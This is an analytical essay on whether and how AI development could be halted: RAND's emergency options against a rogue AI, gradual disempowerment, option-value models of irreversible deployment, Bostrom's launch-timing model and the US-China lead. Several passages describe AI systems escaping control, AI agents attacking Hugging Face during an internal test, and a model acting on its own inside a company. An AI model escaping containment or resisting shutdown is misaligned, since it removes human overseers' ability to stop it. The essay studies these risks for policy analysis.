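2. Take any harmless program *P* and an input *x*. Write a new program that first runs *P* on *x* and then, if *P* ever finishes, does something harmful.
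3. The new program causes harm if *P* finishes, and causes none if *P* runs for ever. The test would therefore reveal whether *P* finishes.
4. Turing proved in 1936 that no method can determine this for every program and input. The test therefore cannot exist.

The proof shows that no test can be right about every possible program. A test can still correctly approve some programs and reject all those it cannot judge, including many safe ones. Engineers can also prove things about a particular program, especially if they wrote it with such proofs in mind.

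Turing's halting proof is about predicting what a program will do, and people can stop a program without predicting that. A timer that cuts off a computer's electricity after an hour will stop every program on it, including those that would have run for ever. In practice, stopping an AI system is difficult because nobody can work out a large model's future behaviour from its weights, and because an escaped system might be running on machines whose electricity nobody has thought to cut. Turing's theorem does not determine whether engineers will solve the first problem.

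#### Emergency measures

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), written for the American research organisation RAND, examines what the United States could do if ordinary measures had failed. In its scenario, an AI has spread around the world and threatens human survival. The AI can keep going without human maintenance, so it no longer has AI's main physical weakness. Vermeer considers three measures that one country could take at short notice.

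The first is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth so the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering the mainland United States would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. The AI might still survive, because a windowless building with metal siding reduces the field inside to about a tenth, and large data centres may have similar protection. The pulse might do more damage to power grids, which people would need to fight back. Other nuclear states would see what looked exactly like a first strike and might retaliate.

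The United States could instead try to shut down the internet by corrupting the system that routes traffic, disabling the system that translates website names into addresses, or physically disconnecting equipment. But the internet has many alternative routes, so some of it would probably keep working, while essential services would suffer badly. The last measure is to release specialised AI programs to attack the rogue one. Vermeer considers this more precise but speculative, and people might lose control of those programs too.

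Vermeer concludes that none of these measures is likely to be reliable, that governments should plan together before a crisis, and that preventing one matters most. The paper gives good reason not to count on stopping an AI at the last minute. But Vermeer deliberately leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to particular data centres, so the paper does not show that every earlier response would fail. He thinks these local measures are probably critical to any overall strategy. They would work much better if countries had already agreed to use them, since an AI running on servers in many countries could survive if even one country failed to shut its servers down.

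### A society that depends on AI

A government might also be too dependent on AI to stop it, as Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They point out that economies and states serve people partly because companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI could do most of this work better and more cheaply, institutions would have less reason to consider what people want.

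People could lose power gradually without an AI system seizing it or anyone deciding to give it up. A company that refused to replace its staff with AI would lose business to one that replaced them, and a government might fear falling behind its rivals in the same way. Changes in one area would then speed up changes in others. For example, companies that profited from AI could lobby for laws that favoured it, and culture produced by AI could make people more comfortable with these changes. When people objected, they would have little leverage, because a strike wouldn't put pressure on employers who no longer needed their labour.

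The argument is plausible, but people do not lose all influence when they stop being useful. Pensioners do little paid work and are still powerful voters in many countries. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live in states that still need other people, and that nobody knows how well voting rights would last in a state that needed no one. Sienicki and Sienicki would call the result permanent only if people both depended on AI and had lost every realistic way to take back control, such as effective decision rights or the option of replacing the systems.

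One way to lose those options is to forget how to do the work. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, model this with two quantities that change together. *H* is human skill at a kind of work, from 0 to 1, and *D* is the share of the work that people hand to AI. Skill changes at the rate

d*H*/d*t* = *α*(*H* + *ε*)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − *βHD*.

The first term represents learning. People learn only from the share of work they still do themselves, 1 − *D*, and they learn faster if they already have some skill. The small number *ε* means they can still learn when they have no skill left. The second term represents forgetting, which increases with the share they delegate, *D*. In a second equation, people delegate more when the AI's ability, *K*, exceeds their own, and when others delegate too.

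In simulations, skill stays above 0.80 as long as *K* is below 0.80. It settles at 0.59 when *K* is 0.85, at 0.16 when *K* is 0.90 and at 0.05 when *K* is 0.95. A small improvement in AI around the threshold of 0.85 therefore causes a large loss of skill. The paper's comparison of AI and human test scores indicates that GPT-4 reached that threshold in 2023.

This threshold comes from a model, and nobody has measured it. Park and colleagues say it should be treated as a hypothesis until long-term studies test it. They have evidence that skills fade. In one study, experienced doctors who had used AI in bowel examinations for 12 weeks detected 21 percent fewer growths without it. Park and colleagues used such results to set the model's rate of forgetting, but a single drop in skill could reflect either a gradual decline or a sudden collapse.

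Their claim that the loss is practically irreversible also needs qualification. They estimate that recovery takes about 1/(*αε*), which is 100/*α* if *ε* is 0.01. But learning speeds up as skill returns. Under their equation, people who gave up AI completely after losing all their skill would regain half of it after about 4.6/*α*. For a skill with a learning rate of 0.5 a year, that is about nine years rather than 200. With the rate of 0.013 that they fit to national mathematics scores, it would be about 350 years if the rate is also yearly. The greater obstacle in the model is that people keep using AI because it remains better than they are, so somebody would have to make them give it up.

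Compulsory practice would help, though less than it first appears. When *K* is 0.90, doing 20 percent of tasks without AI preserves 92 percent more skill, which is the headline figure, but this only raises *H* from 0.16 to 0.31. People would have to do 40 percent of tasks themselves to keep about half their skill.

Shu and Wei suggest limiting what people delegate in the first place. If each action by an AI has a chance *p* of causing an irreversible loss, and the actions are independent, the chance of at least one loss in *N* actions is

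1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

If each action carries a one-in-a-million risk of failure, the chance of at least one failure in a million actions is 63 percent. Shu and Wei would therefore deny AI authority over decisions that are very hard to reverse, direct control of critical resources such as weapons or power systems, and the freedom to expand its own powers without approval. They expect competition to weaken these limits because human review is slow and expensive.

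Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, expect people to have more time to adapt. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and widespread adoption, which they think will take decades. Factories, for instance, took decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. Adoption is especially slow where mistakes can kill people. In the meantime, organisations can keep control with ordinary methods such as audits, monitoring, limited permissions and automatic cut-offs.

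Narayanan and Kapoor also think that attempts to stop models from spreading will fail, and would leave society dependent on a few companies. They would rather prepare society to withstand attacks and failures. Their argument is strong for hospitals and banks but weaker for AI companies, which can use a new model in their own research as soon as they have trained it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so before anyone outside OpenAI could have adopted the main model behind them.

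Resilience is useful even to people who want governments to be able to stop AI. If hospitals can work for a week without AI, a government can order a shutdown more freely because fewer patients would suffer. Anthropic's recall of Fable 5 in June was a mild test of this, because the model had been public for only three days and, according to the company, other available models had comparable abilities. No government has yet tried to shut down all of these models at once.

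## When irreversibility is a reason to wait

In the 1970s economists worked out that whether to put off an irreversible choice depends on what people would learn while they waited and what they would lose. Many irreversible choices turn out well, and postponing a good one delays its benefits. So even if nobody could withdraw an advanced AI system after its release, that alone would not show that people should wait.

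### The value of keeping a choice open

In *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (1974), the economist Claude Henry studied a plan for a motorway around Paris that threatened public forests. A government that spares a forest this year can still build the road next year. If it fells the trees and people turn out to value them more than expected, it can't put them back.

Planners often replace an uncertain benefit with its average and pick the plan with the best total. Henry proved that this leads them to make irreversible decisions too often, even if they don't mind risk. The average ignores the option to wait, learn more, and go ahead only if the news is good. Economists call the value of this option the option value of waiting, or quasi-option value. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher introduced it in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). As the OECD explains,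 it requires uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn more.

Arrow and Fisher did not oppose all irreversible actions. In *Quasi-Option Value* (1985), Fisher and Michael Hanemann quote the original paper's statement that "the effect of irreversibility is to reduce the benefits", which planners then weigh against the costs as usual.

### A worked example

Suppose a government can allow a new AI technology now or one period later. If the technology is harmless, it yields 10 in each of two periods. There is a 20 percent chance that it is harmful, in which case it still yields 10 in the first period but causes a loss of 60 in the second if people are still using it. Between the two periods, everyone learns whether it is harmful. These numbers are illustrative and are not estimates about real AI.

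If people can undo deployment, they will stop using the technology when they learn it is harmful. Deploying now is then worth 10 + 0.8 × 10 = 18. Waiting gives up the first period's benefit and is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, so the government should deploy now.

If they cannot undo it, deploying now is worth

10 + 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 60 = 10 + 8 − 12 = 6.

Waiting is still worth 8, because the government will deploy only if the technology proves harmless. By waiting, it gives up the first period's benefit of 10 but avoids an expected loss of 12, so it should wait even though deploying now has a positive expected value.

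A government that ignored the chance to learn would wrongly deploy now. On today's odds, deploying in the second period is worth 8 − 12 = −4, so the government would think its only alternative to deploying now was never deploying, which is worth 0. The option value is the value of waiting with the new information minus the value of waiting without it, here 8 − 0 = 8. Fisher and Hanemann treat it as a tax on immediate development. If the government subtracts 8 from the 6 it expects from deploying now, it gets −2 and correctly decides to wait.

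The result changes easily with the assumptions:

| Assumption | Deploy now | Wait | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can undo deployment | 18 | 8 | Deploy |
| People cannot undo it | 6 | 8 | Wait |
| People cannot undo it, and only deployment reveals the harm | 6 | 0 | Deploy |
| People cannot undo it, and waiting carries a 10 percent chance of losing 60 to a rival | 6 | 2 | Deploy |

In the third case, a government that waits faces the same gamble in the second period as in the first, but has one less period to benefit. Deploying then would be worth −4, so the government never deploys.

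In the last case, let *q* be the additional chance that waiting leads to a loss *L* to a rival. Waiting is then worth 8 − *qL*, which equals the value of deploying when *qL* = 2. If *L* is 60, the break-even *q* is about 3 percent, so even a small additional chance of losing to a rival would reverse the decision. This figure is low partly because the stakes are low. If the harm and the loss to the rival were both 600, the break-even *q* would be about 18 percent. When both disasters are very large and equally bad, the first period's benefit hardly matters, and waiting is better unless it raises the chance of losing to the rival by about as much as it lowers the chance of the other disaster.

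People may be unsure whether they could withdraw the technology, as they are about many AI systems. If the chance that they could not is *u*, deploying is worth 18 − 12*u*, and waiting is better only if *u* is above 83 percent. They may also be unsure whether they would learn enough in time. If the chance of learning the truth while waiting is *k*, waiting is worth 8*k*, which is better than an irreversible deployment only if *k* is above 75 percent. Amodei's objection to a pause in 2023 amounts to a claim that *k* was low, since he thought researchers would have learned little from the models of that time.

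### If people learn by waiting

Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, economists at MIT, apply this reasoning to AI in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). In their model, each sector of an economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may cause a disaster. If it does, each sector using it may be unable to switch back, and the damage is proportional to how good the technology has become.

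People learn about the risk simply because time passes. Let *μ* be the probability that a disaster is coming and *λ* the rate at which it would arrive if so. As long as nothing happens, the probability falls at the rate

d*μ*/d*t* = −*λμ*(1 − *μ*).

If *μ* starts at 20 percent and a disaster would take 20 years on average to arrive, *μ* is still about 8 percent after 20 years without one.

Let *N* and *O* be the output of a sector with the new and the old technology, *η* the chance that the sector gets stuck, and *δ* the damage as a multiple of *N*. In the simplest version, a sector should switch when

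*N* − *O* > *μλη* [*O*/(*ρ* − *g*ₒ) + (*δ* − 1)*N*/(*ρ* − *g*ₙ)].

The left side is the immediate gain from switching, and the right side is the expected loss from a disaster. The bracketed terms are the old output that a stuck sector permanently loses and the damage beyond what the new technology produces, both discounted at the rate *ρ*. The old and new technologies grow at rates *g*ₒ and *g*ₙ.

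Acemoglu and Lensman conclude that society should adopt the technology slowly at first and speed up as it becomes more confident. They also find that if the technology's damage would exceed its output, faster growth should eventually slow its adoption. As *g*ₙ approaches *ρ*, the last term in the formula becomes enormous, because damage in a stuck sector grows almost as fast as people discount it. A short delay sacrifices little by comparison, since most of the benefits lie far in the future. If the damage is smaller than the output, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

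In one numerical example, the assumed chance of disaster is 20 percent, the damage is one to five times a sector's output, and the chance of getting stuck with the new technology is 50 percent. The old technology grows by 2 percent a year. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8 percent.

These are not recommended dates for AI. In the example, the new technology starts out no better than the old one, so society gives up almost nothing by waiting at first. The model also has only one decision-maker, with no rival who gains from the delay, and it covers the use of a technology across the economy, not the training of new AI models. Acemoglu and Lensman themselves urge caution, noting that early adoption might teach people about misuse and that faster adoption could be best if regulation prevented misuse.

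### If people learn by using AI

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), the economist Joshua Gans assumes instead that regulators discover harm only when people use AI, and that wider use makes discovery more likely. His model has two periods. AI yields a benefit *b* in each and, if it is harmful, causes damage *d*, which is larger than *b*. The regulator initially assigns probability *μ* to AI being harmful and multiplies second-period values by a discount factor *D*.

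If people can stop using AI, full adoption in the first period is worth

*b* − *μd* + *D*(1 − *μ*)*b*.

Suppose that *b* is 10, *d* is 20, *μ* is 60 percent and *D* is 0.9. The regulator expects to lose 2 in the first period. But there is a 40 percent chance that AI proves harmless, in which case the second period adds 0.9 × 10 = 9. Full adoption is therefore worth −2 + 0.4 × 9 = 1.6, so even a regulator who thinks AI is probably harmful should allow it for a while to find out whether it is.

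Gans compares this with what he calls lab learning, in which researchers can discover the harm without public use, as in Acemoglu and Lensman's model. The table shows how the prospect of learning changes the best rate of adoption in the first period:

| How people learn | If they can stop using AI | If they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| By using AI | Faster | Slower for an optimist; can be faster for a pessimist |
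| In the lab | No change | Slower for an optimist; no change for a pessimist |

An optimist here is a regulator who expects AI to do more good than harm on today's evidence. If adoption is irreversible, an optimist has a reason to hold back some of the adoption they would otherwise have allowed. A pessimist, who would otherwise have allowed none, may accept a little in order to learn.

Fisher and Hanemann already thought that most environmental questions could be studied without developing the site. An oil company has to drill exploratory wells to find out how much oil lies off the California coast, but biologists can study the medicinal uses of wild plants without anyone clearing the land.

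Some effects of AI can be found by testing before release, and others only through use. Researchers can test whether a model helps with hacking before the public has it, and OpenAI's agents showed their most alarming behaviour during an internal test. But nobody could have learned in a laboratory how doctors' skills change after months of working with AI. Gans is mainly concerned with harms like lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks, which a government can observe and respond to. His argument for faster adoption doesn't apply to a loss of control, because the first clear sign of harm may come too late for anyone to respond.

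The hardest case is a danger that people can discover only by building the system, because Barnett considers training almost impossible to reverse. Delaying training helps only if researchers can learn about the danger from weaker models or theory.

#### Starting small

People can often learn by using a technology without using it everywhere. In the worked example, suppose that deployment is irreversible and that a trial in a fraction *f* of the economy is enough to reveal the truth. The trial yields 10*f* in the first period. If the technology is harmless, everyone adopts it in the second, and if it is harmful, only the trial sectors suffer. The trial is then worth

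10*f* + 8 − 12*f* = 8 − 2*f*.

With *f* at 5 percent, this is 7.9, compared with 6 for full deployment and 0 for waiting. Fisher and Hanemann likewise thought that much depends on how much development it takes to learn anything.

Several economists recommend staged rules of this sort. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, would have a regulator either release a system immediately or restrict it to a trial, then use the trial's results to decide whether to release or withdraw it. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, propose a fixed tax on risky research combined with a strict cap on experiments, a rule meant to perform well however learning happens. Gans (2024), in *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, also prefers small experiments to a pause, because they can reveal problems while people can still limit the damage.

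The arithmetic depends on the assumption that a small trial can do only a little harm. That is reasonable for an AI tutor in a few schools, but not for a system that might copy itself, because one escape from a small trial could do as much damage as an escape from a large one.

### Precaution can be irreversible too

In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein applies option value to regulation. He recommends that when a harm is irreversible and regulators don't know how large or likely it is, they buy an "option" to prevent it later, which means accepting some burden now. Barnett's proposals to count chips and require reports from AI companies are options of this kind. They keep a later halt possible, and their burden is fairly small because they don't stop anyone's work now. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock argue that anyone who thinks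 transformative AI is possible should support radical efforts to keep such choices open.

But Sunstein argues in *Paralyzing Principle* that every choice carries risks, so a government trying to guard against all of them would have to forbid every step, "including no step at all". A rule against irreversible harm would forbid releasing an AI that nobody could recall. It would also forbid a delay that let people die whom the AI could have saved, or that gave a rival a permanent lead. Someone would still have to compare these losses to decide between release and delay.

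### Lives and growth lost to delay

Delay can also have a lasting economic cost. Acemoglu and Lensman cite a forecast that AI and other automation could add 0.6 to 3.6 percentage points to annual growth in the United States. If AI added 1.8 points and governments delayed it by a year, output would be about 1.8 percent lower in every later year than without the delay, for as long as the faster growth lasted. A pause in training would cost less, because people could keep using existing models and would lose only what better ones would have added.

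The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote an influential book on the dangers of superintelligence in 2014, now emphasises the lives at stake. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he notes that about 170,000 people die every day, and compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that would otherwise kill the patient.

His simplest model assumes that people now have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence succeeded and medicine kept everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, they would have about 1,400. Let *x* be the chance that it kills everyone instead. Launching it then increases average life expectancy if

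(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97 percent. That striking figure depends on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence gave people only 20 extra years, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 percent.

The choice between launching now and never also leaves out waiting for better safety. In Bostrom's next model, people die at a yearly rate *m*₀ before the launch and *m*₁ after a successful one, while the risk of catastrophe falls at a rate *r*. It is best to launch when that risk has fallen to

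(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*).

With his death rates of 1/40 and 1/1,400, the formula gives these waiting times:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Initial risk of 20 percent | Initial risk of 50 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | Launch at once | Launch at once |
| 10 percent | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50 percent | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90 percent | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

Waiting is pointless if safety hardly improves, and a short wait is enough if it improves very fast. The longest waits lie in between.

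These results favour early launch partly because they assume a constant death rate of 1/40, which means that 2.5 percent of people die every year. The actual rate is about 0.76 percent, or 62 million deaths a year, because most people are not yet old. With that rate in Bostrom's formula, an initial risk of 20 percent that falls by 10 percent a year justifies waiting about 11 years instead of 8 months. The true wait would be somewhat shorter, since the people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age, but still far longer than 8 months.

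Bostrom also counts only the interests of people alive today. Someone who also cares about future generations would accept a much longer delay to avoid extinction. Even people alive today would disagree about waiting, since an 85-year-old has much more to lose from a ten-year delay than a 15-year-old. In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a critic expected people to quote the paper as loose support for acceleration. Bostrom said there that he would not, all things considered, endorse counting only the interests of existing people, and that he had examined that viewpoint as one part of a larger question. Häggström reads the paper as mostly in favour of rushing, and in *Full speed ahead* he calls accelerationism "abhorrent" under present circumstances.

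Bostrom often recommends a pause, but a late one. He expects safety research to advance fastest just after developers have a system capable of superintelligence, because they can then study that system and use it to help with the research. His advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", with a pause of months or a few years between building the system and fully deploying it. Like Amodei, he thinks time is most useful when researchers can learn from the models they have. But his pause would come after the training that Barnett wants to prevent. During the pause, thieves might steal the weights or the system might act on its own inside the company, so the plan requires much better containment than OpenAI managed in July 2026.

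### A sudden jump after a pause

A pause may also make later progress more abrupt. Bostrom warns that if chips and algorithms keep improving while training stops, companies could make a very large advance as soon as the pause ends. The world would have had no time to get used to intermediate models. In the worst case, the pause would last until someone could train a dangerous model on consumer hardware.

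Suppose a two-year pause stops large training runs but not research, and the compute needed for a given model falls by a factor of three each year, the lowest estimate Barnett cites. When the pause ends, one chip can do the work that took nine at the start. A company could then skip a generation of models that would have shown researchers what was going wrong. Anthropic's six-week delay also lets progress accumulate, on a smaller scale, because the company's other research continues.

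This is a good objection to a pause that covers only training. But it doesn't show that such a pause makes dangerous AI arrive sooner, because without the pause the stored progress would have gone into models earlier. Researchers may also have used the two years to improve safety. Governments could reduce the jump by raising the permitted size of training runs in steps, with tests at each one. They could also limit chip production and research so that less progress accumulates, but that would require far more control over companies and scientists.

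### Temporary controls that become permanent

Bostrom fears that an apparatus strong enough to enforce a pause could push the world towards totalitarianism. A brief pause could also become a permanent ban without anyone choosing one, because another short delay might seem sensible each time the date for resuming arrived. The people in charge might always be healthy and young enough to wait decades for the benefits, since others would replace them before they were old enough to want those benefits quickly.

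In the worked example, let *c* be the chance that a temporary ban never ends. Waiting is then worth 8(1 − *c*), which is less than the 6 from deploying now if *c* is more than 25 percent. A permanent ban would be less final than extinction, since a later government could repeal it, but repeal would not help the people who had died in the meantime.

The danger of a pause depends on who pauses. Bostrom thinks the safest case is a leading company slowing down alone, because its pause ends when a competitor catches up. A national moratorium could last longer, and he worries that an exemption for national security would move AI work into the armed forces. A strictly enforced worldwide ban carries the greatest risk of becoming permanent, because the reach and enforcement that make it effective would also leave nowhere to continue the work.

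A law can lower this risk by expiring on a fixed date unless legislators vote to renew it. But companies and rival states can then prepare for that date. If they expect the limits to end in two years, they have good reason to spend those years collecting chips and developing better algorithms, which would make the jump in AI capabilities afterwards larger.

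## How large the American lead is and what a slowdown would cost

The longer the American lead over China, the longer the United States can pause AI development without losing it. But "lead" can mean at least four things: American companies may have more capable models, do research faster or have more compute, or the American economy and armed forces may use AI more. A country can be months behind in models, years behind in compute and ahead in factory robots.

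### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI, a research group, combines the results of many tests into a single score for each model. By that score, every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. Sacks's estimate of six to nine months, which Moriarty reported in June 2026, is close to that average. The writer Dan Wang gave the same range in November in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*.

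These figures depend on how people convert scores into months. Companies release models at intervals, so a Chinese model's score usually falls between those of two American ones. Suppose American companies release a model that scores 150 in January and one that scores 158 in July, and a Chinese company releases one that scores 154 in September. The Chinese model is eight months behind if measured from the January model, two months behind if measured from the July one, and five months behind if American scores are assumed to have risen steadily between the two. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, prefers the last approach, fitting smooth lines to the scores.

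Estimates of the gap depend on how it is measured. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, had lagged the best closed models by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on its index. But it also found that the frontier had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate an 8-point gain takes about seven months. Percentages can make the gap look even smaller. Caixin Global (2026) reported that Stanford's AI Index put the top American and Chinese models only 2.7 percent apart, but that figure does not measure how long it would take to close the gap.

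On 16 July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. *China has subverted the AI race* (Cain, 2026) reported that independent evaluators ranked it third on a leading capability index, behind two American systems. The ranking covered only released models. The agents that attacked Hugging Face that month ran mostly on a research model that OpenAI had not released, so the best American laboratories may be further ahead than their products suggest. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind as the United States restricted access to chips and to the outputs of American models.

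### How much more compute the United States has

The gap in compute is much larger, at about seven to one by Wang's estimate. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) examines one site, a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia, through satellite images. Cottier and Bye used the cooling equipment to estimate how much power the buildings could use, and Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips were probably inside. They concluded that the site had as much computing capacity as 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

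Horinger has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. Horinger could have anywhere from 36,000 to 141,000 chips, so the share could be as low as 3 percent or as high as 12 percent. Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites that probably match or slightly exceed Horinger. This comparison shows how much compute each country has in one place, which matters for large training runs, but not how much it has in total.

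Production figures suggest that China will struggle to close the gap on its own. According to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026), Huawei is on course to produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much compute as Nvidia. The gap between the two countries is smaller because Nvidia sells worldwide and Chinese companies also use its chips, including some they rent abroad or smuggle in.

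China can still produce a competitive model despite its shortage of chips. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) explains that export controls affect a whole industry more than any single training run. A Chinese company can gather enough chips to train one good model even while the country lacks the chips to run many copies of it.

### Forethought's case that the United States can afford to slow down

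If the important lead is in compute, slowing research may not cost much. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, makes this argument for the research organisation Forethought. Companies might, for example, accept a cap on the compute they spend on research while they go on deploying AI. The argument has four steps:

1. The United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China.
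2. A leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart.
3. More compute speeds up research, because a laboratory can run more experiments at once and employ more AI researchers. Some experiments have to wait for the results of others, so 3.5 times the compute gives perhaps 1.9 times the speed.
4. The American laboratory could therefore match its rival's speed with a fraction of its compute and spend the rest on safety and security.

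The third step amounts to taking the square root of the compute ratio, since √3.5 is about 1.9. The American laboratory would need 1/3.5, or 29 percent, of its own compute to match the Chinese laboratory. If it used twice as much compute for research as the Chinese laboratory, it would be about 1.4 times as fast and its lead would still grow.

Parrack adds that slowing down might not cause any overall delay. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already set OpenAI back by weeks to months, and a steadier pace might have prevented some of these setbacks.

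The figure of 1.9 is an estimate of the speed advantage that compute could give, and the record since 2023 does not match it. A laboratory that works 1.9 times as fast as its rival gains 0.9 months of lead every month, or almost 11 months a year. If American laboratories had gained at that rate since 2023, Chinese models would now be more than two years behind instead of about seven months. Parrack can fairly reply that compute has only recently begun to replace human researchers, and that the figure assumes the two laboratories have equally capable AI. Chinese companies have also been able to copy American methods and models, and if they continue to do so, the real advantage may stay well below 1.9.

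Chinese laboratories might also make up for a lack of chips by inventing more efficient methods. Epoch AI points out that this narrows the gap only if the methods help Chinese laboratories more than richer competitors. A tenfold gap in compute, for example, stays tenfold if everyone adopts the same methods.

Parrack considers the objection that China could pool its compute while the United States could not. Suppose China has 1 unit of compute in total and the United States has 9, with a fifth of the American compute, or 1.8 units, at its largest laboratory. If China put everything into a single project, the American laboratory would have only 1.8 times as much compute and would work about 1.3 times as fast. In *Why America Wins*, AI Futures Project makes the same point with earlier figures. It estimated that DeepSeek had barely 1 percent of the world's advanced compute and OpenAI had 5 to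 10 percent, and thought China could catch up by concentrating its chips better than the United States did. China would have to take chips from companies now using them for other things, which would be costly but not impossible.

### What a three-month halt would cost

Suppose that the United States is six months ahead and its laboratories stop research for three months while China's continue. The lead falls to three months. If American laboratories then work 1.9 times as fast as Chinese ones, they gain 0.9 months of lead each month and are six months ahead again after

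3 / (1.9 − 1) = 3.3 months.

The general formula for a halt of *h* months is *h*/(*s* − 1), where *s* is the American speed relative to China's. The result is very sensitive to *s*. The last column of the table shows 1/*s*, the fraction of their current speed to which American laboratories could slow down indefinitely without losing any of their lead.

| American speed relative to China's | Time to regain three months of lead | Slowest pace that keeps the lead |
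|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 3.3 months | 53 percent of full speed |
| 1.3 | 10 months | 77 percent |
| 1.1 | 30 months | 91 percent |
| 1.0 | Never | 100 percent |

Even at 1.9, the halt leaves the American lead 5.7 months shorter than it would otherwise have been. The lead ends at 6 months, where it started, instead of growing to 11.7 months over the same 6.3 months.

A steady slowdown avoids the dip. At 53 percent of full speed, American laboratories would take about 25 months to fall a year behind the progress they would otherwise have made, and China would get no closer. If Parrack's estimate is right, Amodei could therefore have the extra year he wants without using up the lead. If the two countries work at the same speed, that extra year would leave the United States six months behind China.

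Rules milder than a full pause would reduce the American lead far less. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Scott Alexander estimates that the measures safety advocates propose would affect the race by perhaps 1 to 2 percent. If they used 2 percent of American compute, a tenfold compute advantage over China would become 9.8-fold. His estimate does not cover a full pause, which most of its supporters want China to join.

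### Theft and distillation

A thief who copied the weights of the best American model would immediately erase the lead in capability. Parrack says frontier laboratories are not on track to protect themselves against a determined state, so the United States cannot rely on its lead. China would still have fewer chips to run the stolen model on. If American research continued 1.9 times as fast as China's, it would rebuild a six-month lead in a little under seven months, but a theft every four months would keep the lead below four months.

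Slowing down to improve security can preserve some of the American lead. Suppose the United States is six months ahead, the two countries work at the same speed, and theft of the American model would erase the lead. If a three-month halt made theft impossible, the United States would be certain to keep a three-month lead. Without the halt, it would keep the full six months only if nobody stole the model, so the halt gives a larger expected lead if the chance of theft is above 50 percent. A company that could secure its weights without stopping research would preserve the full lead.

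Distillation is slower than theft, but it doesn't require a break-in, because a company can do it by asking the stronger model many questions. On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Distillation is common in the industry and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of service restrict its use by competitors.

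Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap with American ones. In Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), an unnamed American official said that Washington considered it the main reason. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Anthropic, which competes with these developers, says they have world-class talent but argues that a shortage of compute would hold them back if they could not exploit loopholes in American export controls.

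If the official is right, a slowdown would shrink the American lead less than the table suggests, because Chinese companies that depend on copying American models would slow down soon after American companies did. If Chinese companies mostly rely on their own research, they would keep going and could overtake American ones. So American officials who cite distillation as evidence that the lead is fragile also give a reason to think that China could not easily take the lead.

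### Smuggled and rented chips

Export controls are the main way the United States tries to keep its lead in compute, and Chinese companies have found ways around them. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) says that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. If each H100 needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that is enough power for a million H100s, or for roughly 12 sites the size of Horinger.

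Part of their evidence comes from trade statistics. The value of servers that China records arriving from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan records sending there. Some difference is normal because China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records their next destination. The gap also includes ordinary servers that China may buy freely. But servers that reached China through Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000, and Nanos and colleagues think only AI servers are that expensive. The trade figures are good evidence that restricted chips reached China, but weaker evidence for the exact amount.

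Uncounted chips would change Forethought's calculation. If the nine-to-one estimate left out a third of the chips that Chinese companies use, the true ratio would be six to one. If the ratio between leading laboratories fell in proportion, from 3.5 to 2.3, American research would be about 1.5 times as fast as Chinese research, and regaining three months of lead would take almost six months.

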